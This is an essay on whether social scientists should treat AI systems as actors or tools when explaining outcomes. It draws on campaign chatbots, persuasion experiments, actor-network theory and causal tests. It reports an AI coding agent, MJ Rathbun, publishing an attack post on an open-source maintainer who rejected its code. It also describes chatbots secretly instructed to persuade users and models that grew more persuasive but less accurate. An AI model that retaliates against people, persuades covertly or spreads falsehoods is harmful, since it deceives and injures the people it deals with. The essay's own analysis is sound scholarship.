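# When social scientists should treat AI systems as actors rather than tools in causal accounts

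## The choice between naming the AI and naming the people behind it

AI systems now contribute to many outcomes that social scientists study, such as votes, loan decisions and the beliefs people pick up from social media. A researcher explaining such an outcome has to decide whether to treat the system as a tool, and name the person or organization using it as the cause, or as an actor, a separate cause whose own behaviour needs explaining. Calling a system an actor here does not imply that it is conscious or to blame. The choice affects which comparisons a study makes and often who is held responsible for the result.

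Ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains that a human almost always writes and sends the opening message, and the AI steps in once the voter replies. The people who sell these systems describe them differently from the people who buy them. Aaron Sheeks, who runs the AI platform Akillion, offers campaigns "a trained AI employee", and Tom Carroll of the texting platform Convos promises "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". Wilson talks about winning "with the tools that we have". In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House in West Virginia and is "personally pretty against AI", calls the chatbots "another tool" for making voters feel that someone is listening.

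The people behind an AI system include the developer who builds it, the deployer who puts it to use in a particular setting, and the user who interacts with it. In campaign texting, the developer is the company that trained the underlying language model, the deployer is the campaign, and the user is the voter who texts back. The vendor doesn't fit neatly into either the developer's or the deployer's role. Convos, for instance, guides campaigns on how their bots should open a conversation, which makes it a partner in deployment. A campaign can also influence a chatbot without being its developer, deployer or user. Voters now ask their own chatbots about candidates, and in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the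 answers.

Suppose a campaign instructs a chatbot to win over voters, and a careful study finds more support for the candidate among people who talked with it than among similar people who did not. The researcher could write "the chatbot changed votes" or "the campaign changed votes using a chatbot". *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes a similar result from an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The experiment measured stated support, not votes, but a researcher describing its result would face the same choice between the two sentences.

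A sentence naming the AI and a sentence naming the people behind it can both be true of the same result. Each is a causal claim, so it rests on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one factor had been different. Nobody can observe the same voter both with and without a conversation with an AI, so experimenters change one factor, keep the rest the same and see whether the outcome changes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 language models. When they told the models to supply facts and evidence, opinion moved by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. They also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer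 gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. One version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the other.

A campaign writes the instruction, so the effect of changing it is a reason to name the campaign. OpenAI did the post-training without any campaign's involvement, so the gap between the model versions is a reason to name the model or OpenAI. The two figures are not shares of the credit that add up to a whole, because an attempt to persuade someone in conversation requires both the instruction and the model.

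How much the chatbot seems to have contributed also depends on what the campaign would have done without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for the same policies in text chats. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a non-political chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. A campaign that would otherwise have sent nothing can credit the chatbot with the whole shift of about 13 points, while one that could have hired the debaters should credit it with 4.6. When the AI was held to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage came from writing more and faster. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) made a similar substitution in a survey of people in the United States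 and Britain. It asked respondents to imagine either a human campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their mind, with the same campaign goal and techniques in both versions.

Users belong in the causal account as well, because what they choose to discuss affects whether a chatbot can persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation that the researchers assigned. In the covert group, 40 per cent of participants never had a conversation in which basic income came up, so the chatbot had little chance to change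 their views on it. The tenfold gap can't be attributed to users' choices alone, however, because one chatbot hid its purpose and the other did not.

Researchers and lawmakers who start from "the chatbot changed votes" will compare models, look into their post-training and check their claims. They may find, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025, that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If they start from "the campaign changed votes using a chatbot", they will ask whom the campaign texted, what it told the bot to do and who paid. Those facts are harder to get. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, told NPR that candidates do not want to share their "secret sauce".

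Remedies divide in the same way. Vargiu and Nai expect future rules to include transparency about post-training objectives, which would fall on developers, and limits on political outreach, which would fall on campaigns. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure does not correct a model's tendency to get facts wrong, and retraining one model does not stop a campaign from switching to another.

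### Three questions inside the word "actor"

Vargiu and Nai call conversational AI systems potential "political actors" and then ask "who controls this capacity?" Both make sense, because the word "actor" covers three separate questions. The first is what made a difference to the outcome, which experiments and formal tests of causation can address. The second is what has agency, the capacity to act. Authors disagree about what agency is. Some take it to be a property of a thing, some an effect of its relations, and some a status that others grant. The third is who is accountable, meaning who must explain the outcome and face consequences for it, and this depends on law and morality as much as on the facts.

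Some recent writing uses "actor" only to mean that an AI system makes a difference. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call language models social actors "in a functional sense" because model outputs shape what people decide and which norms they follow. They use a sociological definition that covers any entity whose behaviour influences others within a social system, and they state that the label implies neither conscious intention nor moral agency. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology, has an even broader definition, which includes anything that makes a difference to a course of action. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) has a stricter test, under which an actor must have recognizable boundaries and distinct outputs, and people must be able to regulate or contest it as an entity. An AI system passes this test, but a market does not, because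 a market's movements emerge from the behaviour of many participants. Passing the test does not settle whether an AI system has legal personhood or moral agency.

The answers to the three questions often differ. A credit score can make a difference to whether someone gets a flat or a job, yet few people would say that the score acts, and complaints go to the lender or the scoring company. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Grok's replies made the difference to what users read, but Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate what the companies that control chatbots could do.

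The choice is harder in the case of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the Python library Matplotlib, rejected code that the agent had submitted, and the agent published a post attacking him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously, described the project as a "social experiment" and apologized to Shambaugh. The operator claimed neither to have commissioned the post nor to have read it before publication. Without the agent there would have been no post, so the agent made a difference. Whether it had agency depends on the definition, though by the operator's account it chose a means that nobody had given it. All this rests on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in keeping some distance from the post.

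*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) draws on the philosopher Sven Nyholm to explain how a person can be accountable for what a machine did. When an adult directs a bank robbery in which a child takes part, the two act together and the adult is ultimately accountable. Much of what an AI system "does" is likewise done with people, so it could make sense to hold the user of a self-driving car accountable for a crash even though the user was not steering. The argument responds to philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody seems to be fairly responsible.

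### Feeds, scores, chatbots and agents

AI systems differ widely in how much room they leave for human choice. A feed algorithm ranks material made mostly by other people, so what a reader comes to believe depends on the people who posted, the company that decided what the ranking should reward, and the reader's own clicks. A scoring system turns a person's record into a number or category that someone else usually acts on. The person scored may never deal with the system, in which case its user is the loan officer or recruiter.

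A chatbot writes text in reply to a user, who can steer the conversation, argue back or leave. An agent receives a goal and works towards it over many steps, using software and accounts, and each step depends on the results of the one before. A person may see only the end product. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and its operator rotated between several AI models, so the case has one deployer and possibly several developers. Shambaugh did not build the agent, set it to work or ask for its help, and so fits none of the usual roles.

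These differences affect whether to treat a system as a tool or an actor because they change how many human decisions lie between its output and the outcome, and how much of its behaviour still needs explaining once the instructions are known.

### Why the question has become pressing

Buyers of current AI systems specify far less of what the system does than buyers of older tools did. A campaign chooses every word of a leaflet, but when it uses a chatbot it sets only the aim and some rules, and the system composes each reply. One of the instructions in the 2025 persuasion experiments was "Be as persuasive as you can". In the election experiments that Vargiu and Nai describe, the researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models. The instruction cannot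 explain that difference, so a researcher has to look at the models and what they learned from.

Agents can also take up subgoals that nobody specified. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. That motive is his interpretation, but if the operator's account is right, a researcher would find no human instruction to attack him. People who judge such cases seem to care about who held the intention. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned cause and blame to whichever party held it, human or AI.

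In *Field Theory*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) describes three kinds of work that AI creates for the social sciences. AI is a question for theory, because researchers have to return to older accounts of technology and power, such as Max Weber's on rationalization and W. E. B. Du Bois's on machinery and racial inequality, and extend them. It is an object of study, which for Nelson includes the minerals, energy, workers and companies behind a model as well as the model itself. It is also a research tool, for example for tracing cultural change across millions of documents. "Tool" here means a scientist's instrument, and a study can use one AI system as a tool while treating another as an actor.

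Nelson's essay gives some support both for naming the AI and for naming the people behind it. Nelson writes that machine-learning systems can generate outputs that were "not programmed in advance" and that their developers may not anticipate. Research on automated trading describes algorithms that queue, compete and deceive one another in electronic order books, producing dynamics that no individual designed or fully controls. Naming only the traders would leave out most of these dynamics. But Nelson also rejects the idea that AI is a force acting on society from outside, and argues that its effects vary with design, context and how power over building and deploying it is distributed.

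Opacity is the clearest example. Researchers often cannot tell why a system produced a given output. Nelson attributes this to economic and political strategy as well as to the complexity of the model, since companies choose to release systems they do not fully understand and profit from keeping them closed. The same concern applies to deployers. Nelson cites Sarah Brayne's ethnography of the Los Angeles Police Department, which found that predictive policing expanded surveillance of marginalized communities while insulating the people who used the software from accountability. An account of those patrols that treated only the algorithm as an actor would also insulate them.

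## Actor-network theory and later accounts of who counts as an actor

Actor-network theory, the school of sociology with the broadest definition of an actor, began in Paris in the early 1980s as a way of studying science and technology. Its main founders were Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law. In their work on shellfish, doors and sailing ships, they had to decide whether a thing that contributes to an outcome counts as an actor in its own right, as researchers now must with chatbots. More recent writers on AI have answered differently. Some treat agency as a status that people grant, some call AI a social actor because it functions as one, and some insist that it remains a tool.

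Thermostats and printing presses are useful test cases for these answers. A thermostat turns the heating on and off with nobody watching, and printing changed what millions of people believed. If the reasons for calling AI an actor apply equally to a thermostat or a printing press, they don't identify anything distinctive about AI.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The theory's best-known case is a failed attempt to farm scallops in Brittany. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who had seen scallops farmed in Japan. There, the larvae attached to collectors, which are net bags hung in the sea, and grew out of reach of predators. Stocks in St Brieuc Bay were falling, and nobody knew whether the French species would attach in the same way.

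Callon followed three rules. He took no side among the people he studied, whether they were arguing about scallops or about society. He did not decide beforehand what belonged to nature and what belonged to society. And he described people and things in a single vocabulary, a rule he called generalized symmetry. Under this rule, writers may choose any vocabulary but must use the same one for the technical and social sides of a story.

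Callon used the term "translation" for the process by which one party gets others to take on roles in its plan and ends up speaking for them. Translation has four steps, which can overlap.

The researchers began by defining a problem so that everyone needed them, a step Callon calls problematization. Their reports described fishermen who were ruining themselves by overfishing, scientists who knew nothing about young scallops, and scallops that were vulnerable to predators. The researchers argued that all three would benefit from an answer to the same question, how the larvae attach.

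The next step was interessement, which means placing something between a would-be ally and whatever might pull it away. The collectors physically shielded the larvae from starfish, currents and the fishermen's dredges. Meetings, articles and graphs of the shrinking stock served the same purpose for the fishermen's representatives and other scientists.

In enrolment, the others accept their roles. The researchers tried different depths, places and materials until enough larvae attached. Their colleagues accepted the numbers provided that the researchers credited earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

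In mobilization, a few individuals come to represent a larger group. About a hundred larvae represented every scallop in the bay, and a handful of delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes. By November 1974, three men in a lecture theatre in Brest were speaking for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

In later years the collectors came up empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged the protected area where the young scallops were growing. Callon calls both events "dissidence".

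That choice of word illustrates a strength and a weakness of symmetry. Callon shows that the project needed the larvae to attach as much as it needed the fishermen to hold back, and that the researchers' authority collapsed when both stopped. A conventional history might have treated the larvae as background. But because the fishermen's delegates had made a commitment, other people could reproach the fishermen for breaking it, whereas nobody could reproach the larvae. A vocabulary that describes both cases in the same way leaves out this difference, which is the one that matters for accountability.

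### The door-closer and the test of absence

The theory's most practical rule is to imagine that something is missing and ask what people or other things would have to do in its place. Latour (1992) applies this rule to a door in *Where are the missing masses?*, which starts with a note at a Paris research centre announcing that the automatic door-closer was "on strike". Without hinges, anyone entering the building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it. Without the closer, the centre would have to train every visitor to shut the door or pay a porter to do it. Latour calls this handing over of work delegation.

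A machine that takes over human work also requires certain behavior from people, which Latour calls prescription. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to move fast and keep their distance from one another. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it takes its energy from the person pushing, and Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not get through unaided. It also obstructs people carrying packages, who are more likely to be delivery workers than professors. Applied to AI, the idea draws attention to the kind of person a system presupposes. A credit-scoring system, for instance, works best for people who already have a record of borrowing.

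Imagining something absent is a counterfactual, and its result depends on what replaces the missing thing. Latour compares the hinge with demolishing a wall and the door-closer with a porter, so the hinge appears to do far more. The persuasion experiments had the same problem, since the AI's contribution looked much larger when compared with no political conversation than with elite debaters.

Latour also warns against judging by appearances. In the old hospital at Beaune, in Burgundy, a sixteenth-century mechanical spit has a small figure of a cook's boy called le Petit Bertrand. He smiles and turns his head as he seems to crank the handle, but a falling stone drives the spit. Looking human is no guide to what a device does, since the door-closer does a porter's job without looking like a porter. Similarly, a chatbot's first name and friendly manner don't show whether it contributes more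 or less than an anonymous score in a bank's database.

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) defined an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference, and an actant as such a thing before anyone has given it a shape or character in an account. To test whether something is an actor, a researcher asks whether it changes the course of another agent's action and whether some trial could reveal the change. For Latour, a thing can influence an action without determining it, for example by allowing, encouraging, suggesting or blocking it, so calling a hammer an actor does not mean that it forces people to hit nails.

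### A campaign chatbot, actant by actant

Suppose a voter becomes warmer towards a candidate after texting with a campaign's chatbot. A researcher using actor-network theory would list whatever contributed to that change and ask whether the absence of each item would have made a difference. The evidence on the chatbot's instruction and post-training comes from experiments in which researchers arranged the conversations, so it shows what effects these can have, but not whether they had them in any real campaign.

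| Actant | What it changes | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The person who writes and sends the first text | Opens the conversation; the AI steps in once the voter replies | The voter never reaches the chatbot |
| The campaign's instruction | Sets the side and the style of argument, which affects how far opinion moves | The model answers questions but has no candidate to promote |
| The language model | Composes each reply | Volunteers have to read and answer every message |
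| The developer's post-training | Alters how the model converses and how persuasive it is | The model continues a text instead of holding a conversation |
| The texting platform | Links the model to the voter's phone; one vendor also coaches campaigns on how to open | The campaign has to build the link itself |
| Disclosure laws in North Dakota and California | Put a notice about the virtual assistant in the first message | The voter may take the chatbot for a volunteer |
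| The voter | Decides whether to reply, what to raise and when to stop | There is nobody to persuade |

The table lists people, laws and software in one column, under the same verb. A study that started from "the campaign used a chatbot" might have missed the law and the platform, and one that started from "the chatbot changed a vote" might have missed the person who sent the first text.

Callon's steps add to the list a history of how the actors came together. Someone had to persuade campaigns that they needed this kind of help, and vendors who promise an "AI employee" or the greatest of volunteers are defining the problem so that their product is the answer. The researcher would then look at how the vendors kept campaigns from choosing phone banks instead, whether voters replied as the plan assumed, and who then claimed to know what voters want from a few thousand replies. Voters who stop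 answering would count as dissidents, and so would a model that invents a fact.

Alondra Nelson would add the minerals, energy and workers behind the model to the list of actors, and actor-network theory allows such additions. Latour wrote a comic dialogue in which a doctoral student asks a professor when to stop describing, and the professor answers that the student should stop at the thesis's word limit.

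### What the theory does not supply

The professor in the dialogue also tells the student that actor-network theory is mostly a negative method, a guide to how not to study things. Its main warning is against sorting findings into "technical" and "social" before following the connections. He rejects explanation as a separate stage of the work. He argues that an explanation either adds an actor that the description missed, in which case it belongs in the description, or adds nothing. In the book's introduction, Latour similarly complains that sociologists invoke "social forces" as a cause when these forces are what needs to be accounted for.

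This discipline is useful for studying AI, up to a point. It rules out careless sentences such as "polarization made voters receptive to the chatbot" unless the writer can show what the polarization consisted of and how it reached the voter. But even a full description of one campaign does not show what would have happened in another, and the counterfactual in the door-closer essay remains a thought experiment.

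Actor-network theory also does not weigh one cause against another. Callon states that scallops, fishermen and scientific colleagues were "all equally important", but this is a rule for how to write the account, not something he measured. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) summarizes John Law's study of Portuguese expansion as an account in which ships, astrolabes, trained sailors, winds and the crown's support jointly made long voyages possible, with no one element sufficient. Here, likewise, readers learn that the astrolabe was necessary to the network but not how many voyages would have failed without it. The theory would have identified the factors in the table above, but experiments were needed to measure how much the instruction and the post-training mattered.

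The thermostat and the printing press both qualify as actors under Latour's definition. Without a thermostat someone would have to keep adjusting the boiler, and without a press someone would have to copy books by hand. His own examples include kettles, baskets and television remotes. The theory's distinction between intermediaries and mediators comes closer to separating such objects from AI. An intermediary passes on its input unchanged, while a mediator transforms it, so a researcher cannot infer the output from the input. A working thermostat is close to an intermediary, because the setting on the dial predicts what it will do. It becomes a mediator when it breaks and the tenants, the landlord and the repair company start arguing. A chatbot is a mediator even when it works normally, since the campaign's instruction leaves the content of each reply open. But Latour would resist making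 this a difference in kind. The professor in his dialogue insists that there are no mere tools, "only mediators", and that even choosing charcoal over a pencil changes what the artist draws.

### Two objections and the replies

In their 1992 essay *Epistemological Chicken*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the scallop study. Sociologists of science had spent two decades refusing to take scientists' word for what nature is like. Yet a sociologist who writes that the larvae attached, or failed to, has to get that information from marine biologists. Collins and Yearley argued that treating scallops as actors therefore returns authority to the scientists under study and leaves the sociologist either repeating the experts or doing amateur biology.

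Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that their critics allowed only two kinds of explanation, by nature or by society, when both were outcomes that needed explaining. The scallop study partly supports them. Callon never says whether the species really attaches, but reports what the researchers could get others to accept and how that agreement broke down. Latour later dropped most of the language of symmetry because readers took it to mean that nature and society should both be kept and studied side by side, when he wanted to dissolve the two categories. By symmetry he had meant only that an analyst should not impose in advance a false divide between human intention and a material world of causes.

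The objection applies to AI in a modified form. Social scientists do not need outside experts to tell them what a chatbot does, because they can run thousands of conversations with it. But they depend on the developer to learn what happened in post-training, and developers have commercial reasons to disclose little. Researchers can therefore establish that one version of a model is more persuasive than another and still have to rely on the company's explanation of why.

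*Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle's 2025 study of how AI researchers use the word "agent", summarizes an objection Monica Casper made in 1994. Casper argued that who or what is called an agent is a political question as well as a factual one, and that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people who hold power and ought to answer for using it. She also faulted actor-network theory for leaving the categories "human" and "nonhuman" largely unexamined. The subtitle of her article asks what makes a fetus an agent, and the answer has consequences for the pregnant woman.

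Latour replied to such critics that they explained power badly because they left out objects. Commands and customs fade quickly, he argued, and domination lasts because walls, files, locks and machines hold it in place. On this view, power escapes scrutiny when the software is left out. Callon similarly claimed that translation explains how a few people obtain the right to speak for many silent others. Both replies are good reasons to keep the AI system in the account, but neither stops a company from talking only about the system. Mladenović and Prodanović, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that it is underdeveloped on domination and inequality, and propose joining it to critical social theory, which starts from those questions. The list of actants for the campaign chatbot includes the campaign and the developer, but the reason to single them out when something goes wrong has to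 come from law or morality.

### How scientists share judgement with machines

More recent work in this tradition examines how people divide action between humans and machines. Lee's *Reassembling Agency* (2025) draws on more than a decade of interviews and observation in the biosciences. Lee uses the verb "agencing" for scientists' work of deciding which judgements to leave to a person and which to a machine, and describes three styles of it. These are simplified types that often overlap in a real laboratory.

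In the "concentrated" style, researchers study a few specimens closely, such as animals regrowing a limb, and value human judgement. They worry that an algorithm will distort data they ought to know at first hand. In the "panoramic" style, there are too many samples for anyone to know well, so researchers rely on algorithms to remove noise and make samples comparable, and they worry about hidden bias in the measurements. In the "emergent" style, people prepare data for a machine-learning model and then test its predictions. In a scene Lee assembled from several interviews and conversations, a computer scientist says, with some exaggeration, that 85 per cent of machine learning is data work. The scene also includes an image-recognition system that was meant to detect depression in mothers' faces but also grouped the data by whose face it was, though nobody had told it to look for that.

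Lee concludes that AI changes where judgement happens without removing it. A laboratory that imports an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model also imports choices that people made elsewhere, sometimes years earlier. Lee finds the same reliance on other people's choices in quantitative sociology and epidemiology, where analysts have long used data that others collected, and traces it to the statistics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

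A researcher following Lee would map the points at which somebody could have decided differently and record who or what decided. This method works for hospitals and banks as well as laboratories, but it does not show how much each decision affected the result. The argument for continuity is also based on systems that people train, test and interpret. When an agent chooses its next step from the results of the last one, some of the decision points are inside the machine, and the comparison with nineteenth-century statistics is harder to defend.

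### Agency as a licence

Lee's scientists argue about how much to leave to machines. Other sociologists define agency by that kind of attribution. *The Matrix of AI Agency* (2024), by Fabian Anicker and two colleagues, proposes that sociologists stop asking what agency really is and study how people tell agents from non-agents, and when they begin to treat an AI system as an agent. Agency is then something like a status that only some entities receive and only some people are in a position to grant.

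Timaite and Castelle develop this account by drawing on linguistic anthropology. They describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. They checked six influential definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability, an expectation that an agent will return a favour. The other five located agency wholly inside the individual machine. Timaite and Castelle argue that this leaves out what makes someone an agent in ordinary social life, which is that other people hold them to account.

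Researchers can apply this account by measuring whether users blame or praise a system, ask it to justify itself, or think it owes them anything. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people whether they would give an AI agent a gift and expect one back. Researchers can also study grammar. In some languages the subject of "the boy threw the rock" takes a different form from the subject of "the boy fell", and anthropologists have used such markers in Samoan to see whom speakers treat as agents. In an experiment with ChatGPT that Anicker and Flaßhoff published in 2024, some participants came to see the chatbot as an agent and others did not.

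On this account a thermostat is not an agent, because people may curse it but do not expect reasons from it. Nor is a printing press, because censors held authors, printers and booksellers to account for what it printed. Whether an AI system counts as an agent depends on the user, the setting and the year, so the account is good at registering change. Timaite and Castelle point to driverless cars in California, where the state has both granted and withdrawn permission to operate. The example also exposes a weakness, because California issues those permits to companies and so may be licensing a firm to run a machine rather than licensing the machine to act.

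Timaite and Castelle share Casper's worry about deflected blame. They warn that if the public comes to regard AI systems as agents, companies may try to pass liability on to them, which they call "agency washing". This warning is in some tension with the theory behind it, because if agency is whatever people consistently attribute, a successful marketing campaign would create real agency rather than a false impression of it. They could answer that attribution has to come with enforceable accountability, and they do predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only once people consistently hold systems to account or the law does. A company that promotes its "agent" and then disowns what the agent did has not met that condition.

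The harder problem is that machines do things whether or not anyone has licensed them. Timaite and Castelle criticize experiments on deception in language models for instructing the model to "want" something and so presupposing the agency they report. Their criticism is fair for those designs, but it does not cover MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. By the operator's account, nobody had told it to write the post, and nobody had granted it the standing to complain. The licence account can describe how readers then treated the agent, but it cannot explain why the post appeared.

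### AI as a social actor in a functional sense

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call language models social actors "in a functional sense" because their outputs affect people's decisions and norms. Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024 in *A new sociology of humans and machines*. When people, bots and algorithms interact in large numbers, they wrote, nobody can work out the collective result from the behaviour of the humans alone or the machines alone.

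In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published five experiments in *Computers are social actors*. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. The researchers concluded that people did not respond this way because they believed the machine was human or were thinking of its programmer. The finding about the programmer matters for whether a causal account should name the machine or its makers, because it suggests that people respond to the machine in the moment. Nass later attributed the effect to machines using words, responding to what users do, and filling roles that people normally fill.

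The effect may fade as people get used to a technology. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggested that people respond socially to technology while it is new.

Nass and colleagues measured how people react to a machine. The functional account needs a measure of the machine's effect on a group, which can differ from how people react to it. Research on Wikipedia shows how difficult that effect is to measure. In 2017 Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often automated editing programs undid each other's changes. Over ten years on the English site, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors reverted one another about three times. The researchers read this as conflict that no bot's designer had intended. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker then examined the same kind of data,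 drawing on knowledge of how Wikipedia runs its bots, and found that the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance, such as updating links after a page had moved. The counts showed that the bots made a difference, but working out what kind of difference required going back to the people who ran the bots and the rules they had agreed.

Whether the functional account separates AI from a thermostat depends on which version a researcher adopts. If a social actor is anything whose behaviour influences others within a social system, an office thermostat arguably qualifies, as do many other things besides AI. Nass's cues exclude the thermostat, which neither uses words nor fills a human role, and the printing press, which produces words but never responds to a reader. But because the cues select for resemblance to people, they also exclude feed algorithms and credit scores, which nobody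 converses with, even though both may affect more lives than a campaign chatbot does.

A workable compromise is to treat a system as an actor if its behaviour varies with the people it deals with in ways its instructions do not settle, and if that variation changes what the group does. By this test, a feed that adapts to each reader would count as an actor and a printing press would not. A thermostat would not count either, because the setting on its dial accounts for how it responds to its surroundings.

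### AI as a tool under human purposes

The oldest position in sociology is that objects are not actors. Émile Durkheim granted that material objects affect the speed and direction of social change but denied that they could set it in motion. Max Weber held that a machine can be understood only through what making and using it means to people. Applied to AI, this position gives the tool account, in which an AI system contributes to an outcome as a hammer contributes to a house, and social scientists explain the outcome through the people whose purposes the system serves.

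Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, provides some of the best arguments for the account without quite endorsing it. In a 2023 essay on the "thingness" of AI, she argued that both critics and promoters speak of AI as if it were one coherent thing, which hides the particular techniques, projects and interests the name covers. In an earlier article on autonomous weapons, which Timaite and Castelle discuss, Suchman and Jutta Weber argued that autonomy is a product of the practices that join or separate people and machines, rather than a capacity built into a machine. A sentence such as "AI is changing elections" fails on both grounds, because it names neither a particular system nor anyone who put one to use.

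Researchers who adopt the tool account would study contracts, instructions, budgets and the alternatives that people turned down. If AI is a tool, the same system should produce different outcomes when people use it for different purposes, and similar systems should produce much the same outcome when used for the same purpose. The persuasion experiments support the first prediction, since changing the instruction changed the effect, but they count against the second, because two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness.

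A defender can reply that the difference came from OpenAI's post-training, so people are still the cause and the researcher just traced it to the wrong people. Lee's point about imported choices supports this reply, since a campaign that rents a model also takes on its developer's decisions. The reply works less well where nobody seems to have decided anything, as with the chatbots that made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates despite instructions to stick to facts. People can still hold a maker responsible for a defect it never intended. But finding the defect requires examining the system, and the researcher is then explaining the system's own behaviour, whether they call it a tool or an actor.

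The tool account puts the thermostat, the printing press and the chatbot in one class. This leaves almost nothing unexplained about the thermostat and little about the press, because a misprint usually leads back to the person who set the type. It leaves more unexplained as the gap widens between what people asked for and what they got. Under the tool account, MJ Rathbun is an agent that a person set running and left unsupervised, which is a sound basis for holding that person responsible. But this does not explain why the agent, once refused, wrote an attack on the volunteer instead of submitting better code.

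## Causal tests for treating an AI system as a separate cause

On the tool account, MJ Rathbun's operator caused the attack on Scott Shambaugh, while on the functional account the agent did. Four tests can narrow this kind of disagreement, because each one specifies what a researcher would have to change and what would then have to happen. The difference-making and proportionality tests are about what caused an outcome. The voluntary-intervention test is about where to stop when tracing an outcome back through people and machines, so it is closer to a test of accountability. The adaptation test is about agency.

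### Replacing the system and keeping the instruction

The difference-making test comes from the interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. On this theory, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in a suitably clean way, would change Y. To apply it to AI, a researcher replaces the system, keeps the human instruction and compares the outcomes:

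effect of system A rather than system B = Y(A, instruction I) − Y(B, instruction I)

Y is the outcome, such as the number of people a company hires. The instruction stays in the formula because the size of an effect can depend on the other causes present. For example, one chatbot may sell far more than another when each writes its own messages, but no more when both have to send a fixed text.

Woodward lists four conditions for a clean change. Suppose a company swaps its scoring software to find out whether the software affects whom managers hire. First, the swap alone must determine which software a manager uses, so managers can't go back to the old program when they dislike a result. Second, the swap must affect hiring only through the software. Managers who know the software is new might read applications more carefully, like the patients in Woodward's drug trial example who recover because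 they expect to. Third, whatever prompted the swap must not affect hiring by another route, as it would if the company bought the software as part of a drive to recruit graduates. Fourth, other causes of hiring, such as the number of vacancies, must stay the same.

The change can happen without human action. A server fault that cuts off the software for some managers at random is as good as an experiment. The theory gives human action no special status, so things other than people can be causes. Omissions can be causes too, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant that dies. Likewise, an operator's failure to read an agent's post before publication can be a cause of the harm the post does. Both the agent and the operator can therefore be causes under the test, which does not rank them.

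### Thirty posts and a hundred applicants

The result of a causal test can depend on which outcome a researcher wants to explain. In an invented example, a manager has to fill 30 posts from 100 applicants. The manager would hire 30 and reject 70 with or without a scoring system, but using the system changes some of the people who are hired.

| | Manager alone would hire | Manager alone would reject | Total |
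|---|---|---|---|
| Hired with the system | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Rejected with the system | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The system has no effect on the number of rejections, which is 70 either way. The quota explains that number. If the company opened 40 posts, there would be 60 rejections with or without the system. But 40 of the 100 applicants get a different result because of the system, 20 for the better and 20 for the worse. A researcher who compared rejection rates at companies with and without the system would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

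Other outcomes fall between these two. Suppose 14 of the 20 people who lost a job because of the system were over fifty, compared with 4 of the 20 who gained one. The company then hires ten fewer people over fifty than it would have without the system, and the quota can't explain the difference.

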